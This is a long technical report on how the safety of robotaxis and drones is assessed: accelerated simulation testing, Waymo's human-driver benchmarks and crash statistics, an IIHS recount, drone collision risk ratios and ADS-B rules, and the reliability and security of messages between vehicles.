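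| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed on about one trip in 310, compared with one in 6.3 million in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave crash rates that matched within their precision, and similar mixes of crash types and impact speeds. The track tests used a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, but the surrounding traffic was simulated. They therefore tested how the car moved among other vehicles, but not how well its sensors detected physical ones.

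The agreement is good evidence that the acceleration works, but both methods used the same traffic model. Feng and colleagues treat that model as representative of real roads because they built it from recorded driving. Such recordings contain few crashes, so the model has the least data behind it for the violent manoeuvres that matter most. The study varied only road layouts and vehicle movements, not weather. One version of the training procedure underestimated the crash rate. Comparison with ordinary simulation exposed the error, but that check would take too long for much rarer crashes.

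Later research has addressed some of these problems. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the simulated traffic when the tested car behaves differently from what the test's designers assumed. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) uses maps of risk to guide learning in closed-loop simulation, and cites dense reinforcement learning as a way to expose failures. Engineers can fix the problems that a search for failures finds, but they must weight the results correctly to estimate a crash rate from them.

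### A model of an attentive human driver

Waymo's benchmark model, NIEON, represents a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Waymo acknowledges that no human is this consistently attentive.

Response time is the hardest part to model. In a laboratory, it can be measured from the moment a light comes on, but a car edging out of a side road gives no such clear signal. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the underlying idea of measuring response time from the moment the evidence becomes surprising. For example, if a driver expects an oncoming car to wait before turning across the road, response time is measured from the first sign that the car will not wait.

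Waymo's researchers mark by hand when the surprising evidence begins and when it is complete. A formula fitted to recordings of human drivers converts that interval into a response time, which is longer when the evidence builds slowly. The simulated driver then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², either straight ahead or while swerving left or right. Waymo uses the best of the three outcomes, which favours the simulated driver because a human would have to choose a manoeuvre without knowing the result.

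Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) applied the model to real fatal crashes in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, which Waymo first released in 2022. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them. The researchers excluded crashes involving heavy vehicles or roads with speed limits above 45 mph, among other cases, which left 72. They then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, giving 91 simulations.

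In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash by not repeating that driver's mistake. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. Three of these 39 crashes were unavoidable because another vehicle hit the car from behind. In another 20, the situation never became urgent because the software had slowed early or otherwise driven cautiously. The comparison with the attentive driver covers the remaining 16.

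| Result in 16 urgent conflicts | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that Waymo's software had a lower injury risk than the model in all six cases where the model crashed, mainly because the software responded sooner. However, all six involved a vehicle turning left across another's path, so these cases show little about how the two compare in other conflicts.

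### When the developer chooses the benchmark

Waymo developed the software, the simulator and the driver model, and chose the cases. It limited its freedom to select favourable cases by starting with every fatal crash in one area, and the outside firm that reconstructed the crashes did not know what the reconstructions were for. But the driver model still depends on researchers' judgement of when the surprising evidence begins and ends. If they marked both points half a second later, the model would respond half a second later, and a car travelling at 45 mph covers about 10 metres in that time.

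Independent research on two other driver models shows how much such choices matter. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in and the human driver braked in time. The first model typically braked half a second later than the humans and crashed three times. The second typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the humans and never crashed, but it sometimes reacted to small movements that a competent driver would ignore.

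The first model does not respond until the other car is 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, then always takes 1.15 seconds to react. In that time, a car drifting sideways at 0.3 m/s moves about 0.35 metres, but one cutting in at 2 m/s moves 2.3 metres. Waymo's model avoids the flaw of a fixed reaction time by varying its response time, but it would also benefit from the same kind of outside check.

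The most serious objection is that the attentive-driver model takes over at the speed Waymo's software was driving, so it cannot show whether a careful human would have been going more slowly before the conflict began. In one reconstructed crash, the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit and Waymo's software was travelling at the limit. The model had a higher injury risk than the original driver.

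Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that claims that a crash was unavoidable are unconvincing if a careful driver would have responded to the surrounding risk. His cases include the Santa Monica collision with a child, for which Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) cites a model of an attentive driver. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records. Scanlon and colleagues accept that their model measures only emergency responses, and suggest developing another for behaviour before a conflict.

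### Risk ratios and encounter models for drones

For drones, the usual measure is the risk ratio, which is the collision risk with a detect-and-avoid system divided by the risk without it. Collisions are so rare that engineers usually count near misses, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose 10,000 simulated encounters produce 200 near misses without the system. With it, 40 of those remain, and the avoidance manoeuvres cause 10 new ones. The risk ratio is (40 + 10) / 200, or 0.25.

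The 2020 edition of ASTM's standard F3442 allows a near-miss risk ratio of up to 0.30 for encounters with crewed aircraft that do not broadcast ADS-B, and up to 0.18 for those that do. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) estimates a ratio of 0.004 to 0.24 for two crewed aircraft whose pilots look out for each other. The 0.30 limit therefore allows a drone to avoid fewer near misses than pilots do.

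The paper still concludes that drones meeting the standard would be at least as safe as crewed aircraft, because their small size makes a near miss less likely to become a collision. Its figures imply that about one near miss in 1,000 with a drone ends in a collision, compared with one in 40 between crewed aircraft. For an encounter that would otherwise be a near miss, the collision risk is 0.0003 with a drone and between 0.0001 and 0.006 with two crewed aircraft. The conclusion holds for most of that range, but at the lower end the risk with two crewed aircraft is a third of the risk with a drone.

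These calculations need an encounter model, which generates realistic flights for the simulator. According to *Benchmarking the Processing of Aircraft Tracks with Triples Mode and Self-Scheduling* (2021), MIT Lincoln Laboratory often trains its models on hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded flight. The models are dynamic Bayesian networks, which estimate the probability of an aircraft's next change in speed, direction or height from its current state. The simulator runs each encounter with and without the detect-and-avoid system, then compares the results.

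As on the road, the result depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Drones fly low, where they may meet helicopters and crop-spraying aircraft that move very differently from airliners. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) examines which models suit this airspace. Researchers built one low-altitude model from ADS-B broadcasts, so it leaves out aircraft that don't broadcast, which are the ones the 0.30 limit applies to.

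A risk ratio also does not account for how often encounters happen, so a drone with a ratio of 0.1 beside a busy airfield could be more dangerous than one with a ratio of 0.3 over empty farmland. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) does not cover encounter frequency and considers only two aircraft at a time.

ACAS sXu is a collision-avoidance system for small drones, related to ACAS Xu, whose neural networks researchers verified with Reluplex. Its developers presented it in 2019, but its scores against the ASTM limits are harder to find publicly than Waymo's simulation results. Any such score should be published with the encounter model and sensor range used to calculate it. At a closing speed of 60 m/s, detecting an aircraft 3 kilometres away gives 50 seconds' warning, while detecting it at 600 metres gives 10 seconds.

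### How well the simulator matches reality

A simulator that gives the planner a perfect list of objects cannot reveal crashes caused by faulty perception. Most of the scenarios that Kusano and colleagues describe therefore use real sensor data recorded on a test track. Engineers can change the recorded speeds or positions of other road users to make a conflict more urgent. These recordings contain realistic noise, but only from the path the recording car took. If new software brakes earlier, the simulator has to estimate what the sensors would have detected from the car's new position.

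Some events are too dangerous or impractical to record, such as conflicts at high speed or with a tram. For these, Waymo generates synthetic sensor data that imitates the sensors' range, field of view and noise. Kusano and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on how realistic this data is, and they expected to need more synthetic data for lorries on motorways than for robotaxis.

Before starting a new driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 simulated scenarios on a test track with the same software. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does. In most runs, the simulated car must also be at least as far forward as the real one, so that the car does not slow down better in simulation than on the track.

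This check is useful but narrow. The car must be able to hit its target safely, so the tests use pedestrian and cyclist mannequins rather than other vehicles. Matching collision totals also do not show that the same scenarios ended in collisions. Even if all 70 scenarios matched and were a random sample, up to about 4% of the 13,000 scenarios, or more than 500, could still be mismatched under the zero-failure formula.

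Waymo also checked whether its scenario list was complete. Engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each based on a moment when a test driver had taken over in a conflict that another road user started. The list had no equivalent for 106 of them (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways.

Waymo added the missing scenarios, so the check worked, but a quarter is a large share for a company with more than ten years of road testing. Repeating the count on later events would show whether the list was getting more complete. Automated searches can find other gaps, although the scenarios may then change between releases. Waymo keeps a fixed set so that it can compare releases.

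### Independently designed experiments

Mcity's Henry Liu, who co-wrote the dense reinforcement learning study, told Zipper that he wants "designed experiments where we can control the situation", including the weather and road conditions. He found developers' published numbers promising but had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo disputed this and pointed to the crash and location data it publishes.

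Outsiders can use those data to recount Waymo's crashes, but not to test how the car responds in a scenario they choose, such as a foggy crossing. In an independent experiment, an outside organisation could select the scenarios, keep them secret until the test and set the pass mark in advance. Liu has a stake in such work because Mcity runs a test track, but his proposal would resolve the objection that Waymo chose both the driver model and the cases. A few hundred track runs would still be too few to measure a rare crash rate directly, so the organisation would also need importance sampling and a traffic model that outsiders could examine.

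## Evidence on communication between vehicles and between aircraft

In the pedestrian-crossing example, a roadside camera could warn the robotaxi about the woman behind the parked van if its message arrived before she stepped out. Most of the evidence that such messages make driving safer comes from recorded data and simulation. As far as is known, robotaxis make little use of these messages. In the United States, most approvals for drone flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) already rely on position broadcasts from crewed aircraft.

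### What vehicles send each other

The simplest message gives the sender's position, speed, acceleration and heading, with a timestamp and a temporary identity. Other vehicles can use it to detect the sender but not a pedestrian, who carries no transmitter.

In cooperative perception, vehicles also share what their own sensors have picked up. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions, in which vehicles exchange raw sensor data, lists of detected objects, or features, which are the numbers a neural network computes on the way from raw data to objects. Sending raw data preserves all the information but quickly fills a radio channel. Object lists are small, and SAE International and the European standards body ETSI have both defined message formats for them, but they omit anything the sender's detector picked up with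 too little confidence to report, such as a half-hidden figure. Features keep more of this faint evidence, but the receiver's network must be able to interpret them.

### Three cars and a roadside lidar

Most tests of cooperative perception assume a perfect radio. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) recorded three cars and a roadside lidar in 24 scenes at junctions, motorway ramps and car parks, and measured how much data got through on commercial radios. It then tested published methods with the measured radio limits and again with no limit.

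The table gives the mean average precision, at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, for a car that receives data from the other two cars and the roadside unit.

| Method | Data per frame | Time to send | Measured radio | Unlimited radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| CoBEVT | 1.5 MB | 12 s | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| ERMVP | 1.0 MB | 5.2 s | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 0.61 | 0.73 |
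| One car alone | none | none | 0.18–0.24 | 0.18–0.24 |

With an unlimited radio, every method scored at least three times as high as a car alone. V2VNet lost all of that gain with the measured radio. It did better with the roadside unit as its only partner (0.33) than with all three, because each extra sender competes for the same channel. CoSDH, which sends only the most useful parts of the scene, kept most of its gain.

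Cooperation may help less than the single-car scores suggest, because those scores come from older detectors. In the same study, a newer lidar detector on one car scored 0.38 on three-dimensional boxes and 0.56 on boxes viewed from above. The labels cover only cars, so the results do not show how much cooperation would help detect a hidden pedestrian.

Even CoSDH needs 0.9 seconds to deliver one frame from three partners, and a car at 15 m/s travels 13 metres in that time. A more selective method may solve this problem. *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025) reports a delay of 45 milliseconds between lidar capture and combined detection, at a link speed taken from the CooperScene recordings.

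### Old messages and misplaced objects

A car travelling at 15 m/s moves 3 metres in 0.2 seconds, so a position message that old is 3 metres out. The receiver can remove most of this error by moving the estimated position forward at the car's reported speed, if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. If the car began braking at 6 m/s² just after it sent the message, the corrected position is 0.12 metres out after 0.2 seconds and 3 metres out after one second, because the remaining error grows with the square of the delay.

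The sender measures objects relative to itself, so an error of 1 degree in its heading rotates the reported position of every object around it by 1 degree. An object 50 metres away appears to shift by 50 × tan 1°, or about 0.9 metres, which is enough to place a pedestrian on the pavement when she is in the road. Errors in the receiver's own position and heading add to this error.

In experiments on real recordings, communication faults caused moderate losses of accuracy. In *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026), irregular delays of 500 milliseconds reduced average precision by 0.029 for the paper's own method and by 0.058 for another method, which was more accurate when delays were short. *Sparse2comm* (2026) tested lost messages, delay and misalignment separately and found that most existing methods withstand only one of the three. A developer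 who tests only for delay could therefore choose a method that fails when messages are lost.

In *Assemble the Puzzle*, average precision fell by only 0.6 points out of 100 when 30% of data packets were lost at random. Real losses may be less random. If each message has an independent 30% chance of being lost, the chance of losing ten in a row is about six in a million. But a lorry that blocks the signal for one second can stop all ten messages while also blocking the vehicle's view.

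Planned paths change even less than detections. When roadside data arrived 600 milliseconds late, the average path error in *Defer to Plan* (2026) rose by 2.3%, or about 1.4 centimetres. *OmniV2X* (2026) also reports little change with a 500-millisecond delay, or with 30% of the reported objects missing. These results are encouraging, but an average over whole drives can hide rare scenes where a late message matters. *OmniV2X* also ran on a real vehicle in a car park, though with virtual messages.

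Guo and colleagues looked for crashes by connecting four cooperative systems to a simulated car and placing roadside units along its route. They then delayed the messages by 0.5 to 1 second or introduced errors of up to 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees. Their published percentages correspond to 19 routes.

| What the car received | Routes with a collision, normal | With delay | With position error |
|---|---|---|---|
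| Raw data | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Object lists | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Features (F-Cooper) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Features (V2X-ViT) | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Nothing (car alone) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

All four systems did better than the lone car when communication was normal, but three of them did worse than the lone car under one of the two faults. Differences of one to three routes are too small to rank the systems. In one crash, for example, position errors led the car to misjudge where a hidden pedestrian was and hit him, whereas with accurate positions it was alerted to him early and stopped.

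### What a digital signature proves

A sender can sign a message by using a secret key to compute a code from its contents. The receiver checks the code with a matching public key, which a trusted authority has certified. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key sent the message and that nobody has altered it since.

A valid signature does not show that a message is true. A car will put a valid signature on every wrong position it reports, whether the error comes from a misaligned lidar, false satellite signals or an attacker who controls the car.

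Messages between aircraft still need signatures. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) simulated aircraft that exchange messages about who will yield and in what order they will pass. In one forgery test, the aircraft rejected all 166,744 invalid messages with authentication, but accepted 163,874 without it. The tests covered forged, replayed and reordered messages, but not incorrect information from genuine senders.

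### Detecting false reports

Misbehaviour detection checks whether a message's contents are believable. A receiver can reject a sender that claims to be farther away than its radio could reach, or one whose reported speed does not match its changes in position. *VeReMi* (2018) introduced the first public dataset for comparing such checks and found that these two catch different attacks. Neither catches a false report that obeys the laws of physics, such as an invented car driving at a steady speed.

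Receivers can also check reports against their own sensor data and other senders' reports. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated scenes with three to five vehicles, one of which hid a real object or invented one. An existing method, MATE, gives each sender a single trust score, so a sender that reports 20 cars correctly can keep a good score while hiding the one that matters.

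SABER, Liu and colleagues' proposed method, keeps a separate score for each sender's reports on each suspicious object, and the lowest score limits how far the receiver trusts that sender. It also excludes the sender's own reports from the evidence used to judge them. When those reports were included and the threshold stayed the same, detection of hidden objects fell from 90% to 6%.

| One false report in an object list | MATE: attackers caught | MATE: honest senders flagged | SABER: attackers caught | SABER: honest senders flagged |
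|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides a real object | 97.2% | 14.5% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Invents an object | 11.4% | 10.1% | 100% | 5.6% |

ROBOSAC compares a sender's whole list of detections with the receiver's own. When vehicles shared features, it rejected the attacker in fewer than 6% of cases, because one false object hardly changes how well the two lists agree overall.

False alarms would be a bigger problem on real roads than in the standard tests. Before any attack began, SABER flagged about 1.5% of honest senders in the hidden-object cases. If ten senders in 10,000 were hiding an object, SABER would catch nine of them and flag about 150 honest ones, so about one flag in 18 would be correct. According to *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024), 30% of the vehicles in the VeReMi data misbehave. At that proportion, about 96% of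 SABER's flags would be correct.

Researchers still rely on simulated data of this kind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) again uses VeReMi. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) points out that researchers usually score detectors on recorded messages. Such a score does not show whether the car would have braked for a false object before the detector rejected it. SABER needs several frames of evidence and may miss an attack that lasts only one or two.

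Cross-checking also fails where cooperation is most useful. If only the roadside camera can see behind the van, neither the car nor any other sender can check the camera's report. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two conflicting reports can remain unresolved when there is only one honest observer.

### Optional help or a condition of safety

A developer can limit the damage from bad messages by letting them make the car more cautious but never less. For example, a car might pass the parked van at 8 m/s because it cannot rule out a hidden pedestrian. If it responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 9.3 metres. A warning from the roadside camera would slow it further, and a lost warning would leave it no worse off than a car without a radio.

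Suppose the car could instead speed up to 13 m/s whenever the camera reports that the space behind the van is clear. If the camera misses the woman and she steps out 10 metres ahead, the car hits her at about 11 m/s (41 km/h). The camera, its power supply, the radio and the clocks are therefore all safety-critical, and the safety case has to cover them even though the car's developer may not own them.

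Messages are optional only if the system is designed to work that way. Many cooperative systems merge messages with the car's own data inside one network, and Guo and colleagues found that a bad message can then make the car lose or misplace an object it would have detected correctly alone. A safer design keeps the car's own list of objects separate and lets messages add objects to it but not delete them. False reports of objects would still cause needless braking, which is dangerous when another car is close behind, so the car should slow gently until its own sensors confirm the report.

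Today's robotaxis don't appear to need messages from other vehicles, and may not use them at all. Wu and colleagues describe deployed driverless vehicles as "solitary entities". Waymo says its onboard computer identifies objects and plans routes using dozens of sensors on the car. Its description doesn't mention messages from other vehicles, which is weak evidence that its cars don't use them.

China has gone further with roadside equipment. ChinaTalk's *Is China Cooking Waymo?* describes pilot zones where junctions broadcast the timing of their traffic lights and cameras extend a car's line of sight. In Caradisiac's *Robotaxis*, an unnamed Baidu engineer claims that the company's cars receive warning of a pedestrian behind a bus before their own lidar can detect the person. Neither account describes messages from other cars or shows how safely the cars would drive if the roadside equipment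 failed.

### Drones receive ADS-B but rarely transmit it

Aviation safety already depends on communication. A crewed aircraft with ADS-B broadcasts its position at least once a second, and a drone or its operator can receive the signal from several miles away. An aircraft flying at 60 m/s moves up to 60 metres between broadcasts. Air traffic radar takes 5 to 12 seconds per sweep, so the same aircraft moves 300 to 720 metres between sweeps.

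The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how drones use this signal. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) found that the FAA had approved more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers by December 2025 and that most of them relied on receiving ADS-B. Drone companies told GAO that ADS-B was the most effective technology for detecting aircraft that broadcast the signal.

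Some aircraft do not broadcast their position by ADS-B. Gliders and balloons may have no electrical system to power a transmitter. Crop-dusting aircraft and some helicopters stay low, outside the airspace where the FAA requires one, and some military and police aircraft have permission to switch theirs off. ADS-B alone does not help a drone avoid aircraft that aren't transmitting, so its risk ratio for them is 1, the same as having no avoidance system. Hills can also block the signal, and interference with satellite positioning can corrupt it. Transportation Department officials told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable means of detecting and avoiding aircraft.

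Other sensors can fill the gap, but each has weaknesses. Wind and traffic noise interfere with microphones, camera systems misidentify birds as aircraft, and a ground radar covers only one area. Onboard equipment also adds weight, which makes a collision more dangerous.

A pilot cannot count on receiving a signal from a drone. The FAA generally bars small drones from transmitting ADS-B, because signals from large numbers of drones could saturate the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. Drones do broadcast Remote ID, a short-range signal over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth that helps police identify a drone and find its operator. One research organisation told GAO that some Remote ID beacons reach far enough for a pilot to avoid the drone, while others that also meet FAA standards have only a fraction of that range.

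The FAA wants all aircraft to share their positions electronically and forecasts that the first parts of such a system will be working by about 2035. GAO found that the FAA had not set out the actions or technical milestones needed for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. GAO recommended that the FAA assign roles, estimate costs and set milestones, and the Transportation Department agreed.

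### Shared flight plans and formations

In drone traffic management, operators exchange their planned routes and times through service companies before take-off and change any that conflict, so that their drones avoid one another. Monitoring then shows whether each drone stays within the space reserved for it. Delivery companies in the Dallas–Fort Worth area already work this way, and the FAA concluded from their experience that the industry can run much of the system itself. Sharing plans does not help drones avoid a helicopter whose pilot has not filed a plan.

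Drones in a formation fly much closer together, so small errors matter more. Each drone must keep its place relative to its neighbours, using either the positions they transmit or its own camera. At 10 m/s, a position transmitted 0.2 seconds ago is off by 2 metres unless the receiver corrects for the delay. A camera measures relative position directly, without a radio or satellite signal, but its accuracy depends on light and distance.

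The formation-flight proofs that Miao and colleagues cite hold only while each drone's error in locating its neighbours stays within the limits of the perception contract. Errors with a shared cause are a particular danger because they add up along the line. If ten drones fly in a line, each following the one ahead, and low sun makes every camera misjudge the gap by 0.2 metres in the same direction, the last drone will be 1.8 metres out of place. Independent errors of the same size would typically put it only 0.6 metres out. Comparing camera estimates with transmitted positions could reveal the shared error if the sun does not affect both.

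### Right of way over aircraft that do not broadcast

Small drones in the United States must currently give way to all other aircraft. The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would reverse this in some cases. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that drones flying under the rule would have right of way over a crewed aircraft unless

- the aircraft broadcasts its position through ADS-B or another approved device,
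- it is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports,
- it is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport, or
- the encounter is over one of the most densely populated areas.

More than half the comments in the first consultation concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. The FAA then asked for more comments on the subject. According to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, a Transportation Department official has since indicated that the final rule will be close to the public proposal.

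Supporters argue that a drone can reliably avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position, and that a cheap portable transmitter would let almost any pilot keep right of way. An FAA advisory committee with members from across the aviation industry recommended a similar change in 2022. The FAA plans to define requirements for a device that works without an onboard electrical system. In tests, the aircraft's structure and where and how the pilot mounted a portable transmitter could weaken its signal, so carrying one would not guarantee that a drone receives the signal. Some pilots also object to being tracked.

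Pilots' groups want drones to be responsible for avoiding collisions with crewed aircraft. According to AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association insists that drones must detect and avoid all crewed aircraft, including those without a transmitter. The groups' best argument is that a pilot cannot give way to something too small to notice. A drone 1 metre across looks as wide from 500 metres as a pencil does from 3.5 metres. At a closing speed of 60 m/s, the pilot would have about eight seconds to find it and turn. The FAA told GAO that the committee's proposal would be hard to apply to low-flying aircraft without ADS-B and to police or military aircraft that had switched theirs off.

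Drone companies disagree about extra sensors. Amazon supports several layers of protection because transmitters will sometimes fail even when pilots install them properly. Wing argues that the evidence does not support requiring drones to detect aircraft that are not transmitting in Class B and C airspace, and that the equipment would add weight, cost and complexity. Wing has a point, since the FAA already requires ADS-B there and such aircraft should be rare. But the proposal would also make drones there give way to every crewed aircraft, including a police helicopter with its transmitter off. A drone with only an ADS-B receiver could not detect that helicopter, so it could not meet this requirement.

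## Crash and flight records of systems in service

Waymo has the only large robotaxi service record that outsiders can compare with human driving, because it publishes its mileage as well as reporting its crashes. Much less public data is available for drones.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

As of late November 2026, Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million rider-only miles: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

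| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. Its 55 fewer serious crashes are a 94.8% reduction, so the expected number was 55 / 0.948, or 58, and three occurred. These presumably include the two fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. The exact 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so even if the benchmark is exactly right, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The same calculation for injury crashes gives 79% to 85%.

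Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes has changed little as its mileage has grown. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers through December 2025. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave 94% through March 2026, at 220 million miles. Both figures work out to about three serious crashes. Waymo therefore seems to have driven another 50 million miles without another serious crash, while human drivers would have had about eight over that distance.

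The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash.

| Injury crashes by type | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% |

The drop in junction crashes makes up almost half of the total reduction. Rear-end crashes fell least and now account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The software can keep the vehicle from hitting the car in front, but it can do much less to prevent a collision from behind.

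Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that the number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. Many reported collisions are very minor. In 41% of those that didn't involve a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

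For the counties where it operates, Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of total miles driven. It keeps only passenger vehicles and excludes motorways. It counts each vehicle in a crash separately, which avoids the mismatch of units that affected the comparison of deaths.

Waymo then adjusts for location, using crash and mileage data for small areas of the map. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does three-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with a human benchmark of 4.4. If the fleet had 2.8 crashes per million miles, its rate would equal the unadjusted human average but be 36% below the adjusted benchmark.

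Waymo next adjusts for crashes that nobody reports to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo therefore multiplies the injury crash rate for human drivers by 1.47 (1 / 0.68). Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city.

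The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. Another difference favours Waymo. Its crashes count as serious only if both its initial report to NHTSA and the police report describe the injury as serious or fatal, while the human figure requires only the police report. Waymo also marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time. Waymo's count is only three, so if three crashes had been omitted, including them would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

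Both sides of the comparison exclude vehicles that made no contact in a crash. If a Waymo vehicle brakes oddly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash may appear in the federal reports but not in Waymo's crash rate.

Waymo calculates confidence intervals for the crash reductions from a binomial distribution, treating each crash in the combined data as either Waymo's or a human driver's. These intervals account for chance variation but not for errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong estimate of unreported crashes.

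Waymo's mileage is ample for comparing its injury crashes with those of human drivers, but still too short for comparing deaths. Shaun Kildare of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, told Hawkins that the mileage is "a drop in the bucket" beside the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. This objection misunderstands the statistics, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group's crashes. Once the human benchmark covers more than about 100 million miles, adding more human driving hardly changes the interval.

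Waymo's researchers published earlier versions of the comparison, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, so peer reviewers have examined the method. They don't check each new update.

### An outside count by insurance researchers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund. It began with 1,692 crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. They also excluded two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736.

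Human drivers rarely call the police about a scratched bumper, so the researchers read each description and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported the incident. They always counted an airbag deployment, but usually didn't count a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. They judged 159 incidents reportable or possibly reportable, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver.

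Waymo vehicles drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The researchers' judgement about which incidents were reportable affects the size of Waymo's advantage, but not enough to reverse it. They classed 39 of the 64 crashes as only possibly reportable, and without those Waymo's rate would be 88% below the benchmark. They also excluded 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if at least 139 of those were reportable.

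The federal reports record police involvement in 16% of the incidents the researchers dismissed, 42% of the possible ones and 68% of the definite ones, which allows a rough check. If those shares hold for Waymo's driverless incidents, about 83 had some police involvement, and Waymo's rate would still be 59% below the human rate.

The study is not fully independent of Waymo. It uses Waymo's own mileage figures, and two of the three researchers had previously worked with Waymo staff on a checklist of good practice for such comparisons. But the IIHS team classified the crashes and built the human benchmark itself, so the study is a useful test of Waymo's choices.

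### Why the two percentages differ

The 68% and 82% figures differ mostly because the 68% figure includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 81% lower than that of human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

Waymo's cars avoid causing crashes better than they avoid being hit, which helps explain the smaller reduction in less severe crashes. In two-vehicle crashes, they ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but the uncertainty interval for that figure includes zero.

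The sources agree closely on injuries overall but differ widely on San Francisco. The table gives each source's injury-crash rate for human drivers, per million miles. The middle column omits Waymo's correction for unreported crashes because the IIHS figures do not have one.

| Area | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
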